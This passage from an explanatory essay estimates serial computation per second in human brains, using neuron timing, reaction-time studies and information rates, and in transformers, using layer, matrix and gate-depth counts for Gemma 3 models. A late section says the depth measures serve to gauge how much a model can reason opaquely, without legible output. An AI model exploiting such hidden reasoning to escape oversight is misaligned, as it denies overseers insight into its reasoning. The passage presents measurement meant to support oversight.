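A second method is to show another image, called a mask, shortly after the scene. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) reports that a mask arriving about 30 milliseconds after a scene barely affects the earliest correct responses. VanRullen infers that the scene's signals pass through a series of quick stages and that the mask's signals never catch up. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* explains that the delay before the mask indicates the time spent at each stage, not the total. If each stage takes at most about 30 milliseconds, the visual system completes at least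 33 stages a second, which fits the estimate from anatomy.

The fastest responses may involve less thinking than they seem to. *Top-down modulation of visual processing and knowledge after 250 ms* notes that people in these experiments know in advance to look for an animal. The brain can prepare to detect a few telltale features, and an intermediate visual area may trigger the eye movement without the areas that recognize whole objects. If that shorter route had only five synapses, 120 milliseconds would allow 24 milliseconds per step, or about 40 steps a second. The recordings from the temporal cortex are better evidence because they come from near the end of the full route.

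VanRullen thinks awareness of a scene probably requires not only this quick pass but also feedback from later areas to earlier ones, which takes significantly longer. When processing involves feedback, counting the synapses along a one-way route is not enough to determine the number of steps.

### Recurrent circuits

Most neurons in the cortex belong to loops, so one neuron can appear many times in a single chain. We count the steps in a loop by unrolling it, treating each neuron at each moment as a separate link. Two neurons that excite each other and take 10 milliseconds each would form a chain of 100 steps in a second, 50 for each neuron. The chain grows for as long as the loop runs, so the wiring doesn't limit its length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find the same in artificial recurrent networks, whose maximum serial depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens they read.

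Unrolling also shows that a loop between areas can seem like a slower kind of step because each pass through it contains several neural steps. A loop that takes 50 milliseconds and passes through four neurons runs 20 times a second, which amounts to 80 neural steps a second.

A long chain of neural steps may still compute very little. A circuit that holds a telephone number in memory for a second might go through 100 steps without computing anything new. In the Necker cube model, the later updates mainly strengthen an interpretation that is already dominant. The rate of neural steps therefore sets an upper limit on the useful serial depth that a recurrent circuit reaches each second, and a brain may stay well below it.

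Some chains could also run faster than 100 steps a second. Every neuron receives thousands of inputs, so a chain can pass through whichever cells happen to be near their thresholds, at perhaps 3 milliseconds per link. But a link counts as a dependent step only if the neuron needs that particular signal to fire when it does. When hundreds of inputs contribute to each spike, removing one often changes nothing, so a chain of the fastest links can exaggerate the amount of serial computation.

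### One neuron as a deep network

The reply to the print-button objection assumed that a single neuron does a modest amount of computing. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how much by finding how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate one neuron.

They began with an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, a simple model that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit learned to predict the neuron's spikes almost perfectly, to within a millisecond, from the previous 80 milliseconds of input. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random moment with a spike than to a random moment without one. The network scored 0.9971, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

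Next, the researchers tried to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The model includes the cell's branches and twelve kinds of ion channels, the gates that control its voltage. They fed it random patterns of input, then trained artificial networks to predict from the same input when the cell would spike and what its voltage would be.

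A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at successive moments in time, worked with seven layers of 128 channels each. It scored 0.9911 on spikes and accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage. Ordinary fully connected networks failed at every width and depth the team tried. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version in the journal *Neuron*, gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

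Most of this depth came from one type of receptor. An NMDA receptor's response to its chemical signal depends on the local voltage, so each input's effect depends on the activity of nearby synapses. In the model, its effect also fades slowly, with a time constant of 70 milliseconds compared with 3 for AMPA receptors. When the team removed the NMDA receptors and kept only AMPA for excitatory inputs, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had.

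One spike still counts as one step when the neuron is modeled with seven layers, though that step can contain more computation. The neuron's branches work at the same time, so it does not run through seven stages in turn, each taking 10 milliseconds. Its spike comes just as soon whether we describe the cell with one layer or seven, so the rate of neural steps stays the same. Beniaguev and colleagues concluded that cortical networks are deeper than their wiring suggests. If every neuron on the visual route were as complex as their model, the ten-synapse chain would be equivalent to about 70 artificial layers. However, they describe the depth as an upper bound, since training may have missed a smaller network that would work equally well, and they tried only two kinds of network.

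Other evidence is mixed. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes the same test on models of human cells from layers 2 and 3. At every network depth, the imitations of human cells were less accurate than those of rat cells, so imitating a human neuron probably takes a deeper or more sophisticated network. But Coefficient Giving lists a 2018 study by Ujfalussy and colleagues in which a sum of inputs followed by a single nonlinear function predicted the voltage of a detailed model with over 90% accuracy. Coefficient Giving also warns that studies like these use one model to predict another, and nobody knows how closely the detailed models match real neurons. Researchers cannot yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once to find out.

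### The gate depth of one neural step

To compare a neuron with a chip, we need to divide the neural step into smaller operations that both perform. Gate depth counts the sequential steps in a computation built from such operations, called gates. In the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a gate adds or multiplies two numbers or applies a simple function to one number, so a long sum needs a tree of pairwise additions. These gates work on whole numbers or fractions, unlike logic gates, which work on single bits. In their worked example, an artificial neuron with four inputs has a gate depth of four: one for the multiplications, two for the additions and one for the function that determines its output.

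The same calculation for a biological neuron with 10,000 synapses is:

- one multiplication of each input by the strength of its synapse, all at the same time;
- 14 levels of addition, since 2^13 is 8,192 and 2^14 is 16,384;
- one comparison of the total with the threshold.

This makes 16 gates in a row. A neuron with 1,000 synapses needs 12, because the tree has only four fewer levels with a tenth as many inputs. Coefficient Giving notes that a spike either happens or doesn't, so a cell can add the strengths of the active synapses without multiplying. Leaving out the multiplication would reduce the count from 16 to 15.

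The calculation assumes the same simple neuron as before, the perceptron, which Moldwin and Segev (2020) call a highly simplified abstraction in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*. The seven-layer network gives a rough figure for a more complicated cell. If every unit added up 10,000 numbers, the network would be 7 × 16 = 112 gates deep. The real depth is probably lower, since units in the later layers have fewer inputs. At 100 neural steps a second, the brain's gate depth per second would be 1,600 with simple neurons and 11,200 with complex ones.

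At eight clock cycles per gate, the seven-layer imitation takes 896 cycles, just inside the allowance of 1,000 transistor operations per spike in If Anyone Builds It. It avoids the long chain of tiny time steps that a detailed simulation of the cell's voltage needs, and Beniaguev and colleagues found that it ran several orders of magnitude faster. But a faithful simulation of a whole brain would have to advance at least once a millisecond, because a spike can affect another neuron that soon. Running the imitation ten times for every 10 milliseconds would take 8,960 cycles, about as many as the detailed simulation.

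### A working figure

The right number of steps per second depends partly on what the count is for. A simulator that reproduces every spike needs about 1,000 rounds a second, while a researcher studying how cortical areas exchange results might count 10 to 30 loops a second. The working range is therefore 10 to 1,000 steps a second, with a central figure of about 100 for chains in which each neuron waits for its inputs and then fires.

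That central figure is probably right to within a factor of three. The masking experiments suggest at least 33 steps a second in the visual system. A neuron receiving ten times the minimum input takes about 2 milliseconds to fire, and the synapse adds about 1 more, so even strongly driven chains reach only about 330 steps a second. The timing of recognition in the temporal cortex implies a rate close to 100, but it comes from a single pathway where speed would have been an evolutionary advantage. Chains elsewhere in the cortex could be slower, and no comparable count of synapses exists for deliberate thought. Knowing the wiring would not be enough to determine the rate either. Biologists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Coefficient Giving reports that nobody has yet built a simulation that behaves like the real animal across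 a wide range of situations.

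## What counts as one step in deliberate thought

Researchers have a rough count of the neural steps in recognizing a picture, but not in mental arithmetic or in checking a name against a list. Psychologists time the whole operation instead. They give people a task, add one operation to it and measure how much longer people take to answer. Seeing the question and pressing a button should take the same time in both versions, so the extra time is an estimate of how long the added operation takes.

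By this method, a mental operation takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, long enough for several to several dozen neural steps in a row. People also seem to do most of these operations one at a time, which is why multi-step reasoning is much slower than signalling between neurons.

### Scanning short-term memory

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, timed one of the simplest mental operations, comparing a digit with another held in memory. Students saw between one and six different digits, each for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second pause and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. They pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if not.

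Each extra digit on the list added 37.9 milliseconds to the average response. In another experiment, the students used the same list for a whole series of trials, and each extra digit added 38.3 milliseconds. A straight line fits the first set of results closely:

response time = 397 ms + 38 ms × number of digits on the list.

People therefore take about 435 milliseconds to answer when they are remembering one digit and 625 when they are remembering six. Sternberg concluded that they compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another, at 25 to 30 comparisons a second. *Effect of a Simple Experimental Control* (Corbin and Marquer, 2008) cites a later Sternberg paper that gives a time of 35 to 45 milliseconds per digit.

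People also seem to keep checking the list to the end after finding a match. If they stopped at the match, a list of six would take 3.5 comparisons on average when the answer was yes and six when it was no, so the line for "yes" answers would rise half as steeply. But the two lines rose equally steeply. Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory* mentions one possible explanation, that interrupting the search to answer takes longer than finishing it.

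The comparisons might instead all start together, with the answer coming only when the slowest finishes. Longer lists would then take longer, because the slowest of six comparisons usually finishes later than the slowest of two. Sternberg calculated the largest delay that independent parallel comparisons could cause, and the delays he observed were larger. His calculation does not rule out parallel comparisons that slow one another down by sharing a limited resource. *A New Approach for Assessment of Mental Architecture* explains that some parallel models make exactly the same predictions as serial ones. Sternberg reviewed the rival explanations in 2016 and still preferred the serial one, according to Emory University.

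Even if he is right, the comparisons are not strictly dependent steps, because checking whether the test digit is a 7 doesn't require knowing whether it is a 3. The 38 milliseconds is also a measure of throughput, the time from the start of one comparison to the start of the next, so each comparison could take longer than that if they overlap. So 25 to 30 a second is probably an upper limit for deliberate operations that do depend on each other's results.

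### Decisions that queue

A similar queue forms when people have to make two decisions in quick succession. If they have to respond to a tone and then to a number that follows a fraction of a second later, they respond to the number unusually slowly. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

In *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, Sigman and Dehaene (2005) studied the steps of deliberate thought by combining a number comparison with a tone task. In their model, each task has three stages: perceiving the stimulus, deciding and responding. Perception and response can overlap with any stage of the other task, but only one decision can run at a time.

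Suppose that the stages last 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds in both tasks, and that the number appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. The decision about the tone runs from 100 to 300 milliseconds. The person has perceived the number by 150, but the decision about it can't start until 300. That decision ends at 500 and the response at 600, which is 550 milliseconds after the number appeared instead of the usual 400. Showing the number later shortens the wait by the same amount, until there is no wait when the number appears 200 milliseconds after the tone. Researchers can therefore estimate the length of the decision stage from the size of the delay, without measuring brain activity.

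*Timing the Brain* describes how Dehaene divided a simple decision, judging whether a digit is above or below five, into four stages: identifying the digit, comparing it with five, selecting a response and checking for errors. Writing "three" instead of "3" lengthened only the identification stage, while using a digit close to five lengthened only the comparison.

Adding two single-digit numbers feels like one act, but it may also take two or more steps. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* (2017), Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues tracked adults' fingers as they pointed to answers on a number line. For an addition such as 5 + 3, the finger headed first for the larger number and then drifted towards the answer, and the drift grew with the size of the smaller number.

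### Chains of two operations

A direct test of dependent steps has to feed the output of one operation into the next, which neither a memory scan nor a pair of unrelated decisions requires. *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, by Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, gives the example of adding 2 to a digit and then comparing the result with 5.

Sackur and Dehaene tested chains of this kind in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009). They found that the second operation at first works on the digit on the screen instead of the result of the first operation. If the task is to add 2 to a digit and compare the result with 5, the correct answer for 4 is "larger", because 4 + 2 is 6, but comparing the 4 itself with 5 gives "smaller". The two operations overlap even though the task requires them to run in order, and the overlap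 can push a person towards the wrong answer.

Sackur and Dehaene also found that people could carry out each operation on a digit they had not consciously seen, but could not chain the two. They described chaining as slow, effortful and dependent on conscious control.

Passing a result from one mental step to the next seems to take extra time. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) asked people to do two quick tasks in succession. In one condition the tasks were independent, and in the other the second task used the result of the first. Chaining made responses more variable and slowed them beyond the ordinary delay from doing two tasks close together. A rate measured on independent operations, such as Sternberg's, therefore overstates how fast people reason through steps that build on each other.

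According to Dehaene's slides for the Collège de France (2006), the time people need for a complex calculation is close to the sum of the times for its elementary operations. He concluded that in some tasks that need conscious effort, the brain works as "a very slow serial machine".

### Cycle times in cognitive models

Some psychologists have built these results into models that predict how long a task will take. Stuart Card and Allen Newell developed one so that designers of computer systems could compare keyboards and menus before building them. *Are We Ready for a Cognitive Engineering?* (Card and Newell, 1981) divides the mind into a perceptual, a cognitive and a motor processor. On each cycle of the cognitive processor, the contents of short-term memory trigger linked actions in long-term memory, and those actions change the contents of short-term memory. The next cycle works on the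 changed contents, so a cycle is a dependent step by definition.

One estimate puts the cycle at 100 milliseconds, with a range of 25 to 170, based on experiments in which people judge whether two letters match. Matching two identical letters takes one step. Matching "A" with "a" takes an extra cycle to retrieve the letter's name, and recognizing that two different symbols are both letters takes yet another. Each extra level of abstraction added about 70 milliseconds.

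When Card and Newell published the full model with Thomas Moran in 1983, they reduced the typical cycle to 70 milliseconds and kept the range. *Information Processing Models of Users and Dialogues* (Baecker, 1997) reproduces their example of a person pressing a button when a certain letter appears. The person takes 100 milliseconds to perceive the letter, 70 to decide and 70 to move, or 240 in total.

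Later models use a shorter cycle. In EPIC, a computer simulation of how people handle several tasks, the cognitive processor starts a new cycle every 50 milliseconds, according to *EPIC Principles of Operation* (2004). ACT-R, another widely used simulation, also takes 50 milliseconds by default to apply one of its rules. The modellers chose these values to fit reaction times, the same kind of evidence Sternberg used, so the values are not an independent check on his results.

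The models differ on why decisions queue. ACT-R applies only one rule at a time, so decisions have to queue. EPIC can apply any number of rules in one cycle, and delays arise when the simulated person postpones one task to avoid mixing up the responses. *Precis to A Practical Unified Theory of Cognition and Action* reports that EPIC also accounts well for the delay between closely spaced decisions. If EPIC is right, people could in principle overlap more decisions than they usually do. That would raise their throughput, but a decision that needs the result of another would still have to wait for it.

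### Ten bits a second

One estimate of the speed of thought counts information instead of operations. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they based the estimate on existing studies rather than new experiments.

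A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so choosing one of eight carries three. When some options are likelier than others, the average information, or entropy, is smaller:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each option.

An expert typist produces about 10 bits of information a second. They type 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits and the rate would be nearly 48 bits a second. Typists depend on the predictability of English, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters.

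Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to the task. In typing, they count which key a person presses but not how hard, because only the choice of key changes the text. They take the total entropy of the person's actions and subtract the entropy that remains once the task and its history are known. For a typist who makes no mistakes, the remaining entropy is zero because the manuscript determines every keystroke. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the result as how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can eliminate each second.

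They applied the same method to speech, games and memory contests:

| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters a second × 1 bit | 10 |
| Speaking at the pace recommended for presentations | 160 words a minute × 5 characters × 1 bit | 13 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
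| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing StarCraft at peak speed | 1,000 actions a minute × 1 bit | 16.7 |

The cube and the cards matter because they separate taking in information from acting on it, so finger speed cannot be the limit while someone is only looking.

Other entries in their survey are further from 10, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech in 17 languages, and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Zheng and Meister think the figure for speech is too high because it doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language. Their figure of 7 bits a second for top Tetris players also appears to be wrong. They base it on 36 possible placements for a piece and three to four pieces a second, which would give 16 to 21 bits. Such errors hardly matter next to a 100-million-fold gap between the senses and behaviour, but they mean that 10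 is accurate only to within a factor of several.

### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Counting those would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, calling the argument "pretty airtight".

Zheng and Meister consider a different form of unconscious processing, responding to the idea that the brain absorbs a great deal of detail from images without our noticing. They cite an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The stripes limited the angles the kittens saw to 40 degrees out of 180, so even perfect learning of that change would amount to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

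This is a good argument that such learning stores little information about the angles of lines. But it doesn't address Sauerbrei's example, which concerns moment-to-moment control of movement. Keeping balance requires continual corrections to many muscles, which are irrelevant to a typist's task but make up most of a gymnast's performance. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that their method needs a criterion for success, and that an information rate would be hard to define for activities such as dancing and dreaming.

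They also argue that someone with a photographic memory, who could store a page at a glance, should win every memory contest, but the winners still take in roughly 10 bits a second. They call the feeling of seeing a whole scene in detail an illusion, because vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. People fill in the rest because they can look there whenever they like.

### Steps and bits

Bits measure how much an outcome narrows the possibilities, while steps measure the length of a chain of operations, so either can be high while the other is low. Meister told The Transmitter that one way to think about bits per second is as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second, which makes 10 bits a second sound like ten steps of thought a second. Card and Newell's original cycle of 100 milliseconds also gives ten steps a second, but the match is a coincidence.

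In Sternberg's memory task, a person takes many steps to produce few bits. With six digits on the list, they make six comparisons to give a yes-or-no answer, which is 1 bit. A study that Zheng and Meister cite shows the opposite pattern. People saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two. If each name comes from about a thousand common nouns, it carries 10 bits, so two carry 20.

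| | Scanning six remembered digits | Recognizing two drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.625 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Mental operations counted | 6 comparisons | 2 recognitions |
| Operations per second | 9.6 | 4 |
| Information in the answer | 1 bit | 20 bits |
| Bits per second | 1.6 | 40 |

The memory scan involves more than twice as many operations per second but yields one twenty-fifth as much information.

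Longer reasoning widens the gap. Suppose a chess player thinks for ten minutes and then chooses one of 30 legal moves. The choice carries about 5 bits, or 0.008 bits a second, less than a thousandth of a typist's rate. But Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, so the ten minutes contain a long series of mental operations that never appear in the output.

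The 10 bits a second is therefore a limit on throughput, specifically on how fast decisions reach behaviour. Converting it into serial depth per second requires knowing how many operations go into each bit, and that number varies enormously from task to task.

### Mental operations per second

To compare deliberate thought with neurons, we can divide each duration by the 10 milliseconds of a typical neural step:

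| Mental operation | Duration | Operations per second | Neural steps in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a digit with one in memory | 38 ms | 26 | 4 |
| One cycle in EPIC or ACT-R | 50 ms | 20 | 5 |
| One cycle in Card, Moran and Newell's model | 70 ms | 14 | 7 |
| Naming a digit silently, at top speed | About 150 ms | 7 | 15 |
| A whole yes-or-no decision, from seeing the digit to pulling the lever | 435 ms | 2.3 | 44 |

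The figure for silent naming comes from Sternberg's remark that scanning is about four times as fast as the quickest inner speech.

A reasonable range is 2 to 25 mental operations a second, each made of roughly 4 to 50 neural steps. Chains of reasoning probably fall in the lower half, because the fastest figure comes from comparisons that don't depend on one another, and chaining takes extra time. As a rough check, speed-card champions spend about 245 milliseconds on each card, and Zheng and Meister say that in that time they recognize it, store it and fit it into a story. If those three operations run in order, each takes about 80 milliseconds, which is about 12 operations a second.

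The neural step counts in the table were calculated by division, and nobody has counted the steps in a working brain. At 33 neural steps a second, the slowest rate consistent with masking experiments, a 38-millisecond comparison would have time for little more than one step. Either the neurons involved are faster than that or successive comparisons overlap.

Practice makes steps even harder to count. Under the rule Card and Newell use, the time a task takes is proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −0.4, so the hundredth attempt takes about a sixth as long as the first. However, Sternberg's students scanned a list they had used for 120 trials on average no faster than a new one. Experts may therefore gain speed by using fewer operations that each do more work, rather than by doing each operation faster.

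Parallel unconscious work is the largest thing these experiments cannot measure, because they detect an operation only if it delays or changes the response. Some unconscious operations do have measurable effects. According to *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations*, briefly showing someone a sum such as 3 + 4 can bring the answer to mind even when the task does not require it. Nobody knows how many such operations run at once. If they are independent, they add throughput but do not speed up a chain. If the brain can also chain them without awareness, it may complete far more than 25 dependent operations a second. Sackur and Dehaene's results are evidence against this for arithmetic done on instruction, but not for well-practised skills such as speech, in which people choose words, grammar and sounds without noticing the steps.

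## What counts as one step in a transformer

Psychologists have to infer the steps of a thought from reaction times, but a transformer's code specifies every operation and which earlier results it uses. If a model's design is public, anyone can trace its longest chain of dependent steps, though the length of that chain depends on what counts as a step. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, one forward pass is 62 steps long if a step is a layer and 373 if it is a matrix multiplication. If a step is a gate, two careful counting methods give 5,332 and 11,662.

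### The order of work inside a layer

Gemma 3 1B, a smaller model in the same family, represents each token as a list of 1,152 numbers. One layer processes that list in seven stages, the first five of which make up attention:

1. The chip multiplies the list by three tables of weights to get the token's query, key and value. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens matter, and values hold the information to fetch from them.
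2. It multiplies the token's query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score for each earlier token.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one.
4. The chip adds up the earlier tokens' values, weighting each by its share.
5. It multiplies the result by another table of weights and adds the product to the token's original list.
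6. The feedforward block begins by expanding the list to 6,912 numbers and applying a simple function to each.
7. A last table of weights shrinks the list back to 1,152 numbers, and the chip adds these to the list from stage 5.

Each stage needs the result of the one before, but almost everything within a stage can run at once. The query, key and value don't depend on one another, so the chip can compute all three together. Each layer of Gemma 3 1B also has four heads, which run attention in parallel with different queries.

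Tokens that already exist don't have to wait for one another. In layer 10, a token's attention reads layer 9's outputs for the earlier tokens, not layer 10's, so a thousand tokens of a prompt can move up through the layers together. If attention read outputs from its own layer, each token would have to wait for the token before it. The longest chain of dependent steps would then run across the text as well as up the layers, and a 62-layer model reading 1,000 tokens would need about 1,062 layer-steps instead of 62.

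### Four units of count

| Unit | Longest chain in one pass of Gemma 3 27B | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 62 | The designer's description of the model |
| Matrix multiplication | 373 | The main operations in the code |
| Gate | At most 5,332 or 11,662 | The function computed and the permitted gates |
| Clock cycle | At least about 93,000 | The chip as well as the model |

Layers are the easiest steps to count, and their number affects what a model can learn. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) trained transformers to check whether a sequence fits a simple pattern. The number of layers they needed to learn each task closely matched the number that theory requires.

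But a model can use the same layer more than once. In a looped transformer, a block of layers feeds its output back into its own input several times before the model produces a token. A ten-layer model that runs all its layers six times stores the weights of ten layers, but its chain is 60 layer-steps long. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI uses this method in part of GPT-6 Astra. Such a model's specification sheet could list far fewer layers than the number of layer-steps in a pass.

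Counting matrix multiplications as steps is closer to the arithmetic. Six of the seven stages in a layer contain one, all except softmax. Leaving out stages 2 and 4, which multiply computed results by each other rather than by stored weights, gives four, the number Erdil uses. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with six multiplications each, plus a final one that turns the last list of numbers into a score for every word in the vocabulary. But matrix multiplications differ in depth, because adding up 6,912 products takes more successive rounds of addition than adding up 256.

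The number of clock cycles depends on the chip as much as on the computation. At the eight cycles per operation used earlier, a chain of 11,662 gates would take about 93,000 cycles, or 62 microseconds at 1.5 GHz. A model of that depth writing 52 tokens a second would use 29 million cycles per token, about 300 times as many. The extra cycles go to fetching data and to arithmetic that had to wait for a free unit, so a faster chip would change the count for the same model.

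Gates avoid the vagueness of layers and the dependence on hardware, provided that everyone agrees on what a gate may do.

### Gate depth as a minimum

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind allow the same gates used earlier to count the depth of a neuron. A gate can combine two numbers by an operation whose grouping does not affect the result, such as addition, multiplication, or taking the larger or smaller of the two. It can also apply a function to one number. The function may be quite complicated and have several smooth pieces, but a short series of multiplications and additions approximates it at a fixed numerical precision, so each application counts as one gate.

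The depth of a network is then that of the shallowest circuit of limited size that computes the same function:

depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C of size polynomial in S, of the longest path in C,

where S is the number of parameters. "Polynomial" means that the circuit may grow as fast as some fixed power of S, such as its square or cube, but not exponentially. This excludes the giant table of answers, which for n input numbers needs a circuit about n gates deep and exponentially large.

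The restriction matters little for current transformers. Gemma 3 1B takes up to 32,768 tokens of 1,152 numbers each, so n is about 38 million and the table would be thousands of times deeper than the model. The restriction would matter for future designs if they were deeper than their input is long.

Calculating the minimum depth is usually infeasible, because it requires proving that no other circuit of permissible size is shallower. An upper bound can be found from the network's code, which already describes a circuit, except that some of its operations take thousands of inputs. If each of these operations is replaced with a tree of two-input gates, the bound is the length of the longest path through the resulting circuit.

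### A network nine gates deep

Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate the method on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each hidden unit computes its sum and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Gates in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
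| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Units in the first layer have nothing to add, because each receives only one number. Each unit in the second layer receives four numbers, and adding them in pairs takes two rounds. All the units in a layer work at the same time, so the network performs its 47 operations in nine sequential steps.

Making a network wider increases its number of operations much more than its depth. If the hidden layers had 1,024 units each instead of four, every sum would take ten rounds of addition instead of two, and the depth would rise from 9 to 25. The number of operations would rise from 47 to about 2.1 million.

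### Counting through Gemma 3

Most layers of Gemma 3 1B attend only to the latest 512 tokens. For one of these layers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 169 gates in a row:

| Part of the layer | Gates in a row |
|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values | 12 |
| Normalising queries and keys | 14 |
| Encoding token positions and scaling queries | 3 |
| Scoring earlier tokens | 9 |
| Softmax | 11 |
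| Weighted sum of values | 10 |
| Final multiplication in attention | 12 |
| Feedforward block | 28 |
| Four normalisations before and after attention and the feedforward block | 68 |
| Two additions to the token's list | 2 |
| Total | 169 |

Each entry follows the rule used for the tiny network. Computing a query takes one round of multiplication and 11 rounds of pairwise addition to sum the 1,152 products. A normalisation takes 17 gates to square every number in the list, add up the squares and use the total to rescale the list. Including those for queries and keys, normalisations account for 82 of the 169 gates in the layer's depth, nearly half, but only a small part of its arithmetic.

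The model has 22 such layers and four that attend to the whole text. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, each of the four is 181 gates deep, because its sums over tokens are longer. Looking up the first list of numbers and turning the last one into scores adds 48 gates, for a total depth of 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

The team also wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code. It knows the depth of about 75 basic operations and adds them up along the longest path. The program takes a few seconds, while checking a count by hand can take hours, but its results are higher:

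| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 | 27% |

The program overestimates depth because it counts operations in the order the code lists them. Suppose a unit adds up six products and a constant. The code may add the constant separately, which gives a depth of five. Including the constant in the tree as a seventh term reduces the depth to four, since a three-level tree can sum as many as eight numbers.

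Text length has little effect on the number of gates. By the hand count, Gemma 3 27B gains 20 gates each time the text doubles, so going from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 adds about 140 gates, or a little over 1%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many alternative feedforward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The model they tested had 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones of similar active size.

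That comparison exaggerates the effect of the experts. The mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers against Gemma's 48, which accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the 2.75-fold difference in depth. The program also measured it at 512 tokens rather than 128,000. Its depth per layer is 146 gates, against 235 for Gemma, and Gemma's many normalisations could explain much of this remaining difference. Experts run in parallel, so adding more of them makes a model larger without lengthening its chain of gates. But a designer could also build a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers.

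### Redwood's formula

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a more permissive standard that lets each gate do more. They did the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which first published the standard on its blog in September 2026. Both teams want to know how much a model can reason without writing anything people can read, so both measure the longest path between readable tokens. In an ordinary transformer, this is the path through one forward pass.

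In Redwood's standard, a gate can be any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one. The standard also replaces the polynomial limit with a ceiling of 10²⁶ gates. A polynomial limit restricts how fast circuits can grow as networks get larger, so it sets no maximum circuit size for a single model.

For a standard transformer whose layers all attend to the whole text, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

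depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17).

Width is the number of numbers per token, length is the number of tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The formula comes from the six matrix multiplications in a layer, each of which ends in a tree of additions. Three of the trees each add up as many products as the model is wide. The tree at the end of the feedforward block adds up four times as many, which takes two more levels. Together these four trees give the term 4⌈log₂ width⌉ plus the two extra levels. Scoring one earlier token adds up about 128 products, which takes seven levels, and the weighted sum over tokens gives ⌈log₂ length⌉. Everything else in the layer takes about eight gates, so the formula's constant is 2 + 7 + 8 = 17.

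Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, a width of 5,376 and a maximum length of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms round up to 13 and 17, so the formula gives

62 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 62 × 86 = 5,332.

Most of its layers attend to a window of only 1,024 tokens, which needs ten levels instead of 17. Accounting for this lowers the result by 7%, to 4,968.

Sheffield and colleagues found that no open chain-of-thought model has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so doubling it takes about 16 times as many. The Gemma family fits this rule fairly well. Gemma 3 27B has 27 times the parameters of Gemma 3 1B, so the rule predicts 2.3 times the depth, and the hand counts give 2.6. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double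 every three to four years.

### Why careful counts differ

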